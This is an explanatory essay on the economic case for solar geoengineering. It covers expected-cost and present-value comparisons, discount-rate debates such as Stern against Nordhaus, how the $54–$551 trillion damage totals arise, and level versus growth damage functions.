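# Expected climate damages and the economic case for solar geoengineering

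## The argument and the quantities it compares

Solar geoengineering means deliberately reflecting a small share of incoming sunlight back into space to cool the Earth. It does not remove carbon dioxide from the air. Many scientific bodies call it solar radiation modification, or SRM. The most studied form is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would spread fine reflective particles, usually sulfate, through the stratosphere. This layer of the atmosphere begins about 8 km up near the poles and about 20 km up in the tropics.

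The economic case for solar geoengineering is that if a century of warming will cost the world hundreds of trillions of dollars, and a programme costing some billions a year could offset much of that warming, then cooling the planet looks worthwhile even at a considerable risk of doing harm. Bickel and Lane (2012), in *Climate Change, Climate Engineering R&D*, a paper for a project that ranks global spending by its return, thought the potential benefit so obvious that the case for research hardly needed a formal economic assessment. Critics question the damage totals, the odds of failure, the cost assigned to side effects, or whether such a decision should be made by adding up dollars at all. Nearly all of these disputes concern the same few quantities.

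### How reflecting sunlight would cool the planet

Clouds, airborne particles, air and the ground already reflect back into space about 30% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4 watts of extra heat per square metre of the planet's surface, while incoming sunlight averages about 342 watts per square metre. Reflecting roughly another 1% of incoming sunlight would therefore come close to restoring the balance. Parson and Keith (2024) give a figure of the same order of magnitude in *Solar Geoengineering*, a review of the field.

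Volcanoes are the best natural evidence that particles can cool the Earth. When Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991, it threw about 10 million tonnes of sulfur into the stratosphere as sulfur dioxide, a gas that turns into fine droplets of sulfuric acid over about a month. The Earth's surface cooled by about 0.5°C in the following year, according to Barrett's *The Incredible Economics of Geoengineering* (2007), which takes the figure from the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen. *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a briefing from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, puts the peak cooling at around 0.3°C. An eruption is an imperfect guide to a programme lasting decades, because the particles are gone before the oceans have fully responded.

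Particles in the stratosphere fall out within one to two years, whereas sulfate from a chimney stays in the air for only days. Parson and Keith calculate that particles that stay up a hundred times longer give the same cooling with a hundredth of the material. This largely explains why the stratosphere is the favoured place to put them and why the cost estimates are so low.

Carbon dioxide stays in the air much longer than the particles do. After a single pulse of emissions, about 40% leaves the air within 20 years and another 20% within a century, but a fifth remains even after 1,000 years, according to the Royal Society. So the particles need constant renewal, while much of the gas they offset remains for centuries. If the injections stopped suddenly, most of the warming they had been hiding (the masked warming) would return within a decade or two, which is known as termination shock. A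 programme could have to run for centuries, but nobody could say at the outset how long, because that depends on future emissions, how much carbon dioxide people remove, and how sensitive the climate turns out to be.

Heutel, Moreno-Cruz and Ricke (2015), in *Climate Engineering Economics*, trace most of the economic interest in solar geoengineering to three properties: it is cheap next to cutting emissions, it works fast, and it compensates for carbon dioxide only imperfectly. Low cost and speed make the argument attractive, but imperfect compensation brings risks. The oceans go on acidifying, rainfall patterns may shift, and sulfate can slow the recovery of the ozone layer.

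### Expected cost and present value

Two pieces of standard economic machinery turn these properties into a sum.

Expected cost is the sum of the costs of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a householder faces a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of losing $1,000. The expected cost is 0.9 × $100 plus 0.1 × $1,000, or $190. This is the average loss over many such gambles, although no single outcome costs $190. Someone who minimises expected cost is indifferent between this gamble and a certain bill for $190, though many people would pay more to avoid the risk of losing $1,000. Expected cost gives large losses no weight beyond their size and probability. This matters a good deal for climate damages because there is only one planet, so a bad outcome can't be averaged out over many gambles.

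Present value is what a future cost is worth today after discounting. The discount rate, r, is the yearly percentage by which future costs are marked down, so a cost t years away is divided by (1 + r)^t. At a discount rate of 3%, a $1,000 loss 100 years from now has a present value of about $52. At 1% it is about $370, and at 5% it is less than $8. A 10% chance of the same loss has an expected present value of about $5 at a 3% discount rate.

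The present value of a loss that recurs every year forever is the yearly amount divided by the discount rate. Barrett applies this rule in reverse to an estimate that climate change would cost the United States $82 billion in present value, converting it at 3% into a steady loss of about $2.5 billion a year. A reader who sees a damage total in a headline needs to know whether it is a present value or a yearly loss, since here the two differ by a factor of more than thirty.

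### The comparison

With these definitions the argument fits on one line. All the dollar amounts below are present values.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D0 | Climate damages without geoengineering |
| D1 | Climate damages that remain if geoengineering works |
| F | Climate damages if geoengineering fails, for example by stopping suddenly |
| p | Probability of failure |
| S | Cost of the side effects |
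| C | Cost of running the programme |

Without geoengineering the world bears D0. The future that this number describes, with its assumed emissions, growth and adaptation, is the no-geoengineering baseline. With geoengineering, the world bears D1 with probability 1 − p and F with probability p, and pays for the side effects and the aircraft either way. Geoengineering lowers expected cost when

(1 − p)D1 + pF + S + C < D0

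Since S is the least certain item on the left, it helps to ask how large it could be before the gain disappears. The first two terms can also take the form D1 + p(F − D1): the damages if all goes well, plus the expected penalty for failure. Moving everything except S to the right gives the break-even side-effect cost, the largest side-effect loss at which geoengineering still lowers expected cost:

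S* = D0 − D1 − C − p(F − D1)

In words, the room for side effects is the damage that successful cooling prevents, less the running cost, less the expected penalty for failure.

In an invented example, D0 is $100 trillion, D1 is $40 trillion, F is $150 trillion, C is $1 trillion and p is 10%. Cooling prevents $60 trillion of damage if it works. Subtracting the $1 trillion running cost and an expected failure penalty of $11 trillion (a tenth of the $110 trillion gap between F and D1) leaves S* at $48 trillion. The side effects could therefore do nearly half as much damage as climate change would without geoengineering, and the programme would still lower expected cost. If the side effects did no damage, geoengineering would lower expected cost until p reached about 54%, even though failure does 50% more damage than never having started.

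If every climate damage is twice as large, D0, D1 and F all double, and S* rises to $97 trillion. If the damages are instead a quarter of their original size, S* falls to about $11 trillion. With these proportions, S* is always 49% of D0, minus a small running cost, which is why a large D0 makes large risks seem tolerable. The tolerable harm varies by a factor of more than eight across the three cases because the estimate of climate damages changes, while the particles, the aircraft and the ozone layer stay the same.

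It also matters why D0 is large, which the formula doesn't show. If damages double because each degree of warming does twice as much harm, the side effects stay the same, and they could be larger than before without outweighing the benefits. But damages can also double because the baseline assumes a world economy twice as big. Analysts often price side effects as a percentage of world output, as Bickel and Lane do, so doubling the economy doubles S along with D0. The break-even figure then rises in dollars, but the margin of safety as a share of income stays about the same.

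The formula simplifies by counting S and C in full even when the programme fails, although a programme that stops early also stops spending money and causing most of its side effects. F also need not exceed D0. If a programme works well for fifty years before it collapses, the benefit of those years may outweigh the harm of the collapse, in which case geoengineering is worthwhile even when failure is certain. Bickel and Lane point to many modelled cases of this kind. One of the main disagreements between supporters and critics is whether F is above or below D0.

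### From a cheap option to a choice between risks

Solar geoengineering was proposed long before its cost was seriously estimated. In 1965, the first scientific report on climate change to reach a US president considered only one response, making the Earth more reflective. Parson and Keith date the proposal to put particles in the stratosphere to the early 1970s and the first serious engineering cost estimates to a 1992 report from the US National Academy of Sciences. That panel estimated that stratospheric dust would cost pennies per ton of carbon dioxide offset, and said it was somewhat surprised by how low the costs were.

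*An Optimal Transition Path for Controlling Greenhouse Gases* (Nordhaus 1992) supplied the other half of the comparison in the same year. It presented DICE, an integrated assessment model, which links the economy, emissions, warming and damages. Nordhaus used DICE to compare five policies and found that a modest carbon tax would be efficient, whereas rigid targets for emissions or the climate would impose significant net costs. Such a model can be used to calculate D0 and the damages under any other policy. Two years later, in his book *Managing the Global Commons*, Nordhaus used the Academy's figures to estimate that offsetting all current greenhouse gas emissions would cost about $8 billion a year. This was so small that he treated geoengineering as costless, in effect setting C to zero in the notation above.

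Economists then wrote little about the subject until 2006, when Crutzen, a Nobel laureate for his work on the ozone layer, argued for research into stratospheric sulfur because he despaired of emissions falling fast enough. Barrett's article followed the next year. Its title refers to the price of geoengineering, but its subject is the incentive to use it. If the country with the most to gain from cooling would gain more than the whole programme costs, that country has reason to go ahead alone, whatever the others think, and Barrett concludes that somebody would very probably try. If no single country would gain enough, a coalition might.

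Barrett's figures for the United States help test how strong this temptation was. With climate damage of $2.5 billion a year, the country would profit from cooling the entire planet even acting alone if the cost was $1 billion a year, the lowest estimate he quotes, from the physicist Edward Teller and colleagues. At Nordhaus's $8 billion, it would need partners. The calculation also assumes that geoengineering eliminates the damage completely, cannot fail and has no costly side effects, which amounts to setting D1, p and S to zero. Barrett knew this and offered it as a quick calculation that held if the technology was as cheap and effective as its advocates claimed. He listed ozone loss, acidifying oceans and harm to particular countries among the worries, but thought the hard problem was who should decide.

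Later work included the missing terms. Bickel and Lane added to DICE a cost for harm from the particles, proportional to the sunlight they reflect. They estimated that this harm would have to cost at least as much as unchecked climate change to cancel the gain from geoengineering. However, their baseline was a policy of holding warming to 2°C through emission cuts alone, so much of the saving came from avoiding the expense of those cuts. They argued for research and concluded that nobody should deploy geoengineering under current uncertainties. In *Reexamining the economics of aerosol geoengineering*, Bickel and Agrawal (2013) revisited an earlier finding that geoengineering fails a cost-benefit test over a wide range of assumptions when it replaces emission cuts entirely. They changed the conditions under which the world would use it and found that it may pass.

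Heutel, Moreno-Cruz and Shayegh (2015), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Solar Geoengineering*, went further in the sceptics' direction by deliberately assuming very high side-effect damages. The optimal policy in their version of DICE still offset up to about half of the heating effect of greenhouse gases. Because the model also included harm that carbon dioxide causes directly, which reflecting sunlight cannot remove, the policy still cut emissions to zero, though some decades later than it otherwise would have. Geoengineering therefore had a much smaller role than it would have had as a costless and perfect substitute for cutting emissions. Harding and Moreno-Cruz (2016) summarise the course of opinion in the subtitle of *Solar geoengineering*, "from incredible to inevitable and half-way back".

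As S and p became more important to the argument, more of the discussion turned to risk-risk analysis, which compares the dangers of acting with those of not acting and treats neither choice as the safe default. Barrett had already drawn a parallel with the decision whether to destroy the last laboratory stocks of smallpox. Destroying them would end the risk of an accidental release, but it would also end research on drugs and vaccines that the world would need if somebody else had kept a hidden supply.

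Gernot Wagner, a climate economist at Columbia University who co-founded Harvard's research programme on solar geoengineering, has taken this view further than most. Renée Cho's 2024 article *Solar Geoengineering To Cool the Planet* quotes him as saying that in a study modelling a slow build-up of geoengineering to halve warming, "The benefits dwarfed the costs by so much." By Cho's account, Wagner concludes that cost-benefit analysis is the wrong criterion, although so wide a gap would normally favour rapid deployment. He would instead weigh the risks of unmitigated climate change against those of a world that also considers geoengineering, and he supports more research together with a moratorium on large-scale use. Cho does not explain his reasoning, but a plausible explanation is that when an admittedly idealised model produces so lopsided a result, the things it omits probably deserve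 more attention than greater precision about the things it includes.

The Royal Society warns that the methods risk-risk analysis uses to quantify competing risks are hard to apply and often involve value judgements, and that the comparison has to cover a range of possible futures both with and without geoengineering. It also raises a difficulty for either method. Heatwaves and floods would still occur after a programme began, and climate models could offer only limited guidance on how much worse they might have been without it. D0 would then be the cost of a scenario that never happened, so no later measurement could show whether the original estimate had been right.

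## How a century of warming becomes one dollar figure

Economists calculate D0, the damage without geoengineering, in steps that begin with a forecast of the world economy and end with one dollar figure. *Assessing socioeconomic risks of climate change through integrated modelling* (Chang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the models and lists their main parts as scenarios of growth and emissions, a simulation of the climate, an estimate of the damage and a treatment of uncertainty. *Global and Local Climate Damages* (Greenstone, 2023) also includes discounting and equity, where equity means deciding whether a dollar lost by a poor person counts for more than a dollar lost by a rich one.

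### The steps

1. Project the world's economic output (GDP) for every year up to some final date.
2. Project the greenhouse gases that this economy will emit, given an assumption about climate policy.
3. Convert the emissions into warming, usually with a simplified climate model.
4. Use the damage function to turn each year's warming into a share of output lost.
5. Multiply that share by the year's output to get a loss in dollars.
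6. Discount each year's loss to the present.
7. Add up the results.

If Y is output in year t, T is warming and d is the damage function, the loss in that year is

L(t) = d(T(t)) × Y(t)

and the present value of all the losses up to year N is

PV = L(1)/(1 + r) + L(2)/(1 + r)^2 + … + L(N)/(1 + r)^N

A full integrated assessment model adds feedback between the steps. In DICE, for example, climate damage leaves less output to invest, so the economy grows more slowly and later emissions change. But the dollar total still comes from multiplying, discounting and adding.

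### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative, not a published forecast. World output is $110 trillion in 2026 and grows by 2% a year after inflation. Warming rises in a straight line from 1.4°C in 2026 to 3°C in 2100. Each year's loss is 0.4% of output times the square of the warming in °C. The 0.4% is one value from a wide and disputed range.

| Year | World output | Warming | Share of output lost | Loss that year | Same loss discounted at 3% |
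|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $110 trillion | 1.4°C | 0.8% | $0.9 trillion | $0.9 trillion |
| 2063 | $229 trillion | 2.2°C | 1.9% | $4.4 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| 2100 | $476 trillion | 3.0°C | 3.6% | $17.1 trillion | $1.9 trillion |

The yearly loss grows about twentyfold between 2026 and 2100. Warming multiplies it by 4.6 and economic growth by 4.3, so the growth forecast affects the final loss almost as much as the temperature forecast does. After discounting at 3%, the loss in 2100 is only about twice the loss in 2026.

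The yearly losses from 2027 to 2100 add up to $445 trillion before discounting. The next table gives the total at several discount rates. Its last column extends the sum to 2200, assuming warming stays at 3°C after 2100 and output keeps growing by 2% a year.

| Discount rate | Total to 2100 | Total to 2200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $445 trillion | $5,900 trillion |
| 1.5% | $209 trillion | $947 trillion |
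| 2% | $166 trillion | $562 trillion |
| 3% | $108 trillion | $230 trillion |
| 5% | $52 trillion | $67 trillion |

Every figure in this table assumes the same economy, warming and damage function. Through 2100, the total is four times as large at a discount rate of 1.5% as at 5%. Through 2200, it is 14 times as large, because damage after 2100 makes up more than three-quarters of the total at 1.5% but less than a quarter at 5%.

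The final date matters so much because carbon dioxide does most of its harm decades after it is emitted. In *Quantifying Climate Change Loss and Damage*, Burke, Zahid and colleagues (2023) estimated that one tonne emitted in 1990 had caused $4 of damage by 2020 and would cause another $327 by 2100, using a 2% discount rate. An estimate that stopped in 2020 would have missed almost 99% of the damage through 2100.

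Part of the worked example's $108 trillion total also comes from warming that has already happened. If warming stayed at 1.4°C from now on, the losses up to 2100 would still have a present value of $45 trillion at a 3% discount rate. Preventing all further warming would therefore save the other $63 trillion. Saving the $45 trillion as well would require cooling the planet back to its pre-industrial temperature.

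### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually build the discount rate for climate damages from a formula that goes back to the British mathematician Frank Ramsey, who worked on the theory of saving in the 1920s:

r = ρ + ηg

Here ρ (rho) is pure time preference, the yearly rate at which the calculation marks down people's welfare only because they live later, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The elasticity of marginal utility, η (eta), measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer. An extra dollar does half as much good for someone with twice the income if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

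The rule follows from how much good an extra dollar will do in the future. When incomes grow at rate g, that good shrinks by about η times g each year. Pure time preference reduces the value placed on it by a further ρ each year. The sum of the two is the discount rate, the rate at which a future dollar loses value compared with a dollar today. With ρ at 1%, η at 1 and growth at 2%, the discount rate is 3%.

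Of the two reasons for discounting, only pure time preference treats future people as less important. The growth term reflects an expectation that they will be richer. It would be zero if climate change or anything else stopped growth, and negative if incomes fell. In that case, a loss to those poorer descendants could deserve more weight than the same loss today.

Faster growth also has two opposite effects on the total. It increases the damage, which is a share of output, but each dollar lost matters less to a richer world. If η is 1 and the population is constant, these effects cancel, and the total depends only on today's output, the yearly shares lost and pure time preference. The 2% row in the table is an example with ρ at zero. Its yearly shares add up to 151% of one year's output, and 151% of $110 trillion is $166 trillion. The effects cancel only when the discount rate comes from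 the Ramsey rule. An analyst who fixes the rate at 3% and then assumes faster growth will get a larger total.

### Low rates against high rates

The best-known dispute over these parameters followed the *Stern Review*, which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government in 2006. Stern set ρ at 0.1%, to allow only for the chance that humanity dies out before the damage occurs, and η at 1. With growth of about 1.3% a year, this gives a discount rate of 1.4%. Nordhaus answered with a ρ of 1.5%, an η of 2 and growth of about 2%, which gives 5.5%. Both used much the same climate science, and much of the difference between their policy conclusions came from these rates.

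Stern argues on ethical grounds that a person's date of birth seems a poor reason to count their suffering for less, a view Ramsey also held. At 1.5% a year, the welfare of someone living a century from now counts for 23% as much as that of someone alive today, compared with 90% at 0.1%.

Nordhaus argued that the discount rate should match how people actually save and invest. If capital earns 5.5% a year, $1 invested today grows to about $211 in a century. A climate project that returns 1.4% a year turns it into about $4, so future generations would be better off if the dollar were invested in ordinary capital. Nordhaus and those who agreed with him also pointed out that people who consistently followed Stern's parameters would save far more of their income than people do today, which suggests that hardly anyone holds the values behind those parameters.

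Defenders of low rates reply that nobody is setting up the fund. The $211 helps the victims of climate change only if several generations leave the money alone and then pay it to the right people. Market returns also include a reward for bearing risk, and safe government bonds have earned much less than 5.5%. And how much people save for their own retirement is weak evidence of what they owe to strangers in the 22nd century.

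Nordhaus's argument is strongest when a government is choosing between two investments for the same descendants. It is weaker as a way to measure D0, which is meant to describe harm that will happen whether or not anyone pays compensation. A decision about geoengineering involves both questions, so neither side can settle it by definition. Burke and colleagues note that the choice of rate remains controversial, although most economists agree it should not be zero. Their headline figures use 2%, which in the worked example gives a total about three times the total at 5%.

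A high η means that a dollar matters much less to the rich. An analyst who uses one should discount the losses of wealthier future generations heavily, but should also give more weight to losses in poor countries today, which economists call equity weighting. If η is 1, a $1 loss to someone with a tenth of the reference income counts as $10, and if η is 2, it counts as $100. Since most models place the heaviest damage in poor countries, raising η can push the global total up or down.

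Analysts who are unsure of the rate can also average the totals calculated at several rates. Suppose 1.5% and 5% are equally likely to be right. The average of the two totals up to 2100 is $131 trillion, close to the total at a single rate of 2.5%, even though the average of the two rates is 3.25%. The lower rate has more influence on the average over longer periods. Up to 2200, the average is $507 trillion, more than twice the total at 3%, and nearly all of it comes from the 1.5% case.

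### Where $54, $69 and $551 trillion come from

The best-known published totals date from October 2018, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, released a special report on 1.5°C of warming. Axios' *The cost of climate change* reported that week that warming of 1.5°C would cost $54 trillion, 2°C $69 trillion, and 3.7°C $551 trillion.

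The two smaller numbers appear in a box on economic damages in the report's third chapter, the IPCC's *Impacts of 1.5°C of Global Warming on Natural and Human Systems* (2019). The box credits them to a 2018 study by Rachel Warren and colleagues, who used PAGE09, an integrated assessment model built by Chris Hope at the University of Cambridge. The $551 trillion comes from the same research. The Tyndall Centre's *The implications of global warming of 1.5°C and 2°C* (2018), a briefing note from the British climate institute that did part of the work, lists all three totals and rounds the largest to $550 trillion. The IPCC also reports from Warren's study that holding warming to 1.5°C would avoid 22% of the damage expected at 2°C and 90% of the damage expected at 3.66°C, percentages that match the three totals.

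Each of these totals covers damages over many years, although some sources' wording suggests a loss in a single year. The IPCC's box calls them the net present value of "damages from warming in 2100", and the Tyndall Centre lists them among losses in 2100. Hoegh-Guldberg, Jacob and colleagues (2019) state the terms more clearly in *The human imperative of stabilizing global climate change at 1.5°C*, estimating that stabilising at 1.5°C would avoid $496 trillion in damage by 2200, discounted to 2008 and expressed in 2010 dollars. The $551 trillion and $54 trillion totals differ by almost the same amount, $497 trillion, so they must be on the same terms, and the $69 trillion from the same set presumably is too.

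The present value depends on the starting date as well as the final one. At a constant 3% discount rate, restating a 2008 present value for 2026 makes it 70% larger, because every future loss is 18 years closer. Inflation since 2010 would raise the dollar figure further.

PAGE09's discount rate varies across runs and regions. The model runs thousands of times, each time drawing new values for pure time preference and η, and applies the Ramsey rule separately to each region. In its standard settings, pure time preference ranges from 0.1% to 2%, with 1% the most likely, and η ranges from 0.5 to 2, with 1 the most likely. Discount rates start at about 3% on average in rich regions and higher in poorer regions, where incomes are growing faster. The model also applies equity weights, so its present values are not totals of ordinary dollars. In earlier work with the model, about 80% of the equity-weighted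 damage fell in developing regions.

The physical uncertainty is just as large. PAGE09 allows for abrupt changes such as the loss of a major ice sheet, which become possible at around 3°C and more likely with each further degree. A minority of runs therefore produce very large losses and pull the average well above the typical result. In a later set of runs, the mean damage from 4°C of warming was $592 trillion in 2005 dollars, with a 90% range from $70 trillion to $1,920 trillion. The mean is the right number for an expected-cost calculation, but it looks precise only because it averages over this wide range.

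The $551 trillion is the damage in a world with no climate policy beyond the Cancún pledges, which countries made around the 2010 UN climate conference. That may no longer be a sensible baseline. The damage is measured relative to the climate of 1961–1990, so, as in the worked example, some of it comes from warming that has already happened.

### Numbers that do not compare

The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) described three common ways of reporting the total impact of climate change: a percentage of GDP at a given level of warming, a discounted sum over time under a given scenario, and the social cost of carbon, which is the damage from emitting one more tonne. Journalists and advocates also quote losses in a single year and undiscounted sums. The worked example derives nearly all of these figures from one path of damage.

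| Kind of figure | Value in the worked example |
|---|---|
| Loss in 2026 | $0.9 trillion |
| Loss in 2100 | $17 trillion |
| Share of output lost in 2100 | 3.6% |
| Undiscounted sum, 2027 to 2100 | $445 trillion |
| Present value at 3%, 2027 to 2100 | $108 trillion |
| Present value as a share of all discounted output | 1.9% |

The same future damages from warming could be described as $445 trillion to alarm an audience, or as less than 2% of the world's income to reassure it.

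The published PAGE09 results span a similar range. The IPCC reports the model's losses in 2100 as 0.3% of GDP for 1.5°C of warming, 0.5% for 2°C and 2.6% for 3.66°C. If the world economy produces $500 trillion that year, a 2.6% loss is $13 trillion, about one-fortieth of $551 trillion. The two figures are compatible because the larger one includes nearly two centuries of losses, extra weight for losses to the poor and many runs with low discount rates.

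Even the IPCC chapter overstates the agreement between two estimates of the savings from stopping warming at 1.5°C instead of 2°C. Warren's estimate is $15 trillion. *Large potential reduction in economic damages under UN mitigation targets* (Burke, Davis and Diffenbaugh, 2018) inferred damages from how past temperatures had affected national economies, and its estimate is $38.5 trillion by the end of the century. The chapter says that these results agree closely, but as shares of GDP in 2100 the savings are about 0.2% and 3.5%, a difference of more than a factor of ten. The dollar totals are closer largely because Warren's figure, which comes from PAGE09, counts an extra century of losses and gives more weight to poor countries.

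Mixing yearly and cumulative figures causes even larger errors. In their revised manuscript, Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues compare $496 trillion of avoided damage with what they call a total investment in energy of $2.1 trillion to $4.4 trillion. If that were the total, the benefit would be more than a hundred times the cost. Yet they conclude that the benefit is at least four or five times the cost, which makes sense only if the investment figures are yearly. Axios, drawing on the same IPCC report, describes the energy investment as $2.4 trillion per year. Over 35 years, the manuscript's figures would total $74 trillion to $155 trillion.

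A social cost of carbon can lead to the opposite mistake. Greenstone estimates that one year of emissions at the current rate causes about $7 trillion of damage, equal to 7% of world GDP. This is the present value of all future harm from those emissions, not the share of output that climate change already destroys each year. Multiplying it by 74, for the years to 2100, would not give the damage over that period, because past emissions cause some of that damage and much of the harm from later emissions falls after 2100.

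### Damages larger than the world's wealth

Axios pointed out that $551 trillion was more than all the wealth in the world, which it put at about $500 trillion. Estrada and colleagues, who study what happens when geoengineering stops suddenly, use an even larger baseline of $868 trillion. Losing more than all the world's wealth seems impossible, so a reader could fairly suspect a mistake.

But these damages come mostly out of future income, not the wealth people own today. In the worked example, world output from 2027 to 2100 has a present value of about $5,770 trillion at 3%, more than eleven times the wealth that Axios counted. Losing a tenth of that output would be a bigger loss than losing everything people now own. Much of the future output will come from the work of people who aren't born yet, and today's share and house prices don't include their wages. PAGE09 also counts damage to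 health and ecosystems that GDP excludes, and its equity weights raise the total further.

The loss to existing wealth is much smaller. Common Dreams (2016) reported on a study, co-authored by the economist Simon Dietz, of how much climate change would reduce the value of the world's financial assets. On a business-as-usual emissions path, the expected loss was 1.8%, or $2.5 trillion, with a 1% chance of a loss of $24.2 trillion. Even the larger loss is less than a twentieth of $551 trillion. These estimates are useful to investors valuing today's portfolios, but they leave out most of what future workers and their families would lose.

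### Putting the other costs on the same footing

The comparison in the case for geoengineering works only if D0, D1, F, S and C all use the same price year, starting date, final date and discount rate. The popular version of the argument instead compares a century of damage with one year's running cost. Correcting the running cost changes little, because a programme that cost $10 billion a year until 2100 would have a present value of about $300 billion at a 3% discount rate, less than 0.3% of the $108 trillion in the worked example.

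The correction matters much more for side effects. A side effect that cost the world 1% of its output each year would cost $58 trillion up to 2100, discounted at 3% like the climate damage. That is more than half of all the climate damage in the example, even though 1% a year sounds minor beside a damage total in the hundreds of trillions.

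## How much output each degree of warming destroys

In the worked example, the loss in any year was 0.4% of output times the square of the warming. Economists build damage functions like this mainly by adding up the harm to each part of the economy or by looking for the effect of past temperatures in records of economic output. Published estimates of the loss at 3°C of warming range from below 1% of output to above 50%.

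Differences in discount rates explained only about a quarter of the spread in a review of 1,823 estimates of the social cost of carbon, though discounting gets much of the attention. Science Media Center's *Was kostet der Klimawandel?* (2026), a German guide to the research, describes the review.

### Adding up the harm

The older method starts with physical effects. The analyst multiplies lost crops by their price, lost working hours by the wage, flooded buildings by the cost of replacing them, and extra deaths by a monetary value for the risk of dying. The analyst then adds these up and divides by the size of the economy to get the loss at one level of warming. The damage function is a curve drawn through many such points.

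In DICE, Nordhaus used a quadratic curve:

d(T) = aT²

The loss is proportional to the square of warming, so each degree costs more than the one before. In the version of the DICE model that Lint Barrage and William Nordhaus published in 2024, 3°C of warming costs 3.1% of output. The first degree costs 0.34%, the second 1.03% and the third 1.72%.

Only about half of the 3.1% comes from existing estimates of total damage. According to Science Media Center's breakdown, Barrage and Nordhaus took 1.6 percentage points from a statistical summary of the literature. They added 1 point for tipping points, which are abrupt changes such as the loss of an ice sheet, and 0.5 points for harms the literature doesn't cover. The tipping-point figure draws on simulations by Simon Dietz and colleagues, in which tipping points raised the social cost of carbon by about a quarter on average and at least doubled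 it in a tenth of the runs.

*A meta-analysis of the total economic impact of climate change* (Tol, 2024) pooled 69 estimates from 39 studies. At 2.5°C of warming, the average loss was 1.7%, meaning the average person would feel as if they had lost 1.7% of their income. That average covers 13 estimates, which range from a gain of 0.1% to a loss of 5.2%. Twelve of the 13 date from 2006 or earlier. They are not all independent, since one is the average of two others and another is a minor update of an older one.

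The choice of curve makes little difference at moderate warming. Tol fitted a straight line, a quadratic and several other shapes to the estimates, and most of them fitted about equally well. At 3°C the quadratic gives a loss of 1.5% and the straight line 2.4%. What the underlying studies count matters more, and each method has its own gap:

- **Sector-by-sector sums** leave out price changes and the effects of one sector on another, such as water shortages that hurt farming.
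- **Models of the whole market economy** include those effects, but they rest on national accounts and so mostly omit direct harm to health and nature.
- **Comparisons of warm places with cool ones** capture how people really adapt, but they assume that a place that warms will come to resemble a place that is already warm.
- **Surveys of experts** can cover everything, but they rest on opinion. They are also the most pessimistic, with two recent ones putting the loss at 3°C at around 9%.

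Tol concludes that a century of climate change would be no worse than losing a decade of economic growth. He accepts that the estimates are incomplete and probably too low. But he argues that anyone who thinks the real damage is much larger must believe that researchers have missed the most important effects for more than 40 years.

*Methodology Matters* (Howard and Sterner, 2025) pools the literature and reaches much higher figures. It finds a loss of 3.2% at 3°C when it leaves out both catastrophes and effects on the growth rate. According to Science Media Center, the loss rises to 9.2% with growth effects, 12.5% with catastrophes, and 18.5% with both. Howard and Sterner prefer a range of 7.1% to 12.6%. Tol had complained that an earlier review by the same pair misread some papers and counted some estimates twice, but most of the gap between his figures and theirs comes from which kinds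 of study each side includes.

Pooling studies reduces random error, but it cannot account for damages that nearly all of them omit. Researchers have known for years that they leave out ecosystems, conflict and migration because these are hard to price, so Tol's argument is weaker on this point than it sounds. *Developing data-driven damage and adaptation functions for Integrated Assessment Models* (de Bruin, Everett and Cassidy, 2026) criticises existing damage functions for relying on severely limited data, decades-old data, or both, and presents new ones for flooding, illness and death, energy use, labour and tourism. *Comprehensive national climate damage assessments framework applied to the UK* (Rising, Khurana, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) begins similar work for the UK, combining models with expert judgement to value each kind of damage separately.

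### Reading the effect from past temperatures

The second method estimates heat's effect on total output directly, without listing individual harms. Analysts collect data on output and temperature for many countries over many years, then remove the effects of permanent differences between countries, such as geography, and of events that affected all countries in the same year, such as an oil crisis. This lets them compare each country with itself, testing, for example, whether France grows more slowly than usual in years that are unusually warm for France.

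Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel published the best-known study of this kind, *Global non-linear effect of temperature on economic production*, in 2015. It covered 166 countries from 1960 to 2010. They found that output grows fastest at an average annual temperature of about 13°C. Warming therefore helps cold countries and hurts hot ones, which are mostly poor. They also found no sign that economies had become less sensitive to heat over that period. From this pattern, they estimated that warming would leave average incomes in 2100 about 23% lower than they would otherwise be.

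That projection assumed very high emissions, which Science Media Center now calls implausible. But projected losses remain above Tol's even with less warming. In 2018, Burke, Davis and Diffenbaugh applied the same approach to 2.5–3°C of warming and projected losses of 15–25% of output per person by 2100. The 13°C optimum is also disputed. In a 2026 study of European regions, Manuel Linsenmeier found that warming harmed colder regions, benefited those averaging between 14°C and 20°C, and harmed hotter ones.

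This method captures any harm that affects GDP, including harms nobody thought to list. It misses deaths, damage to ecosystems and other losses without a market price, and it captures little of the harm from sea-level rise, because sea level hardly varies from one year to the next. It also uses the effects of hot years to estimate the effects of a hotter climate. People can adapt to a permanent change in ways that they would not for a single summer, which would make the estimates too high. The estimates could also be too low, because a farmer who can draw on a reservoir in one dry year may have no water left after ten.

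### Levels and growth rates

The 2015 study estimated such large losses mainly because Burke, Hsiang and Miguel assumed that heat reduces the growth rate of output, whereas in DICE it reduces the level of output.

Suppose an economy would grow by 2% a year without climate damage. A level effect lowers output by 2%, after which growth continues at 2% a year. A growth effect reduces the growth rate from 2% to 1.8%, so after t years the economy has lost a fraction 1 − (1.018/1.02)^t of the output it would have had without damage.

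| Years after the damage begins | Output lost, level effect | Output lost, growth effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 1.9% |
| 50 | 2% | 9.3% |
| 75 | 2% | 13.7% |
| 100 | 2% | 17.8% |

The growth effect does less damage than the level effect for about the first ten years, and more after that. At a 2% discount rate, the level effect would cost the worked example's $110 trillion world economy $163 trillion up to 2100, and the growth effect would cost it $571 trillion. The growth effect also keeps widening the gap after warming stops. This explains much of why Burke, Davis and Diffenbaugh's estimate of the saving from stopping at 1.5°C was so much larger, as a share of GDP, than PAGE09's.

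Cooling the planet with geoengineering restores most of the lost output if warming lowers only the level of output. If warming lowers growth, cooling prevents further losses but doesn't make up for the growth already lost, so output remains lower than it would have been without the warming.

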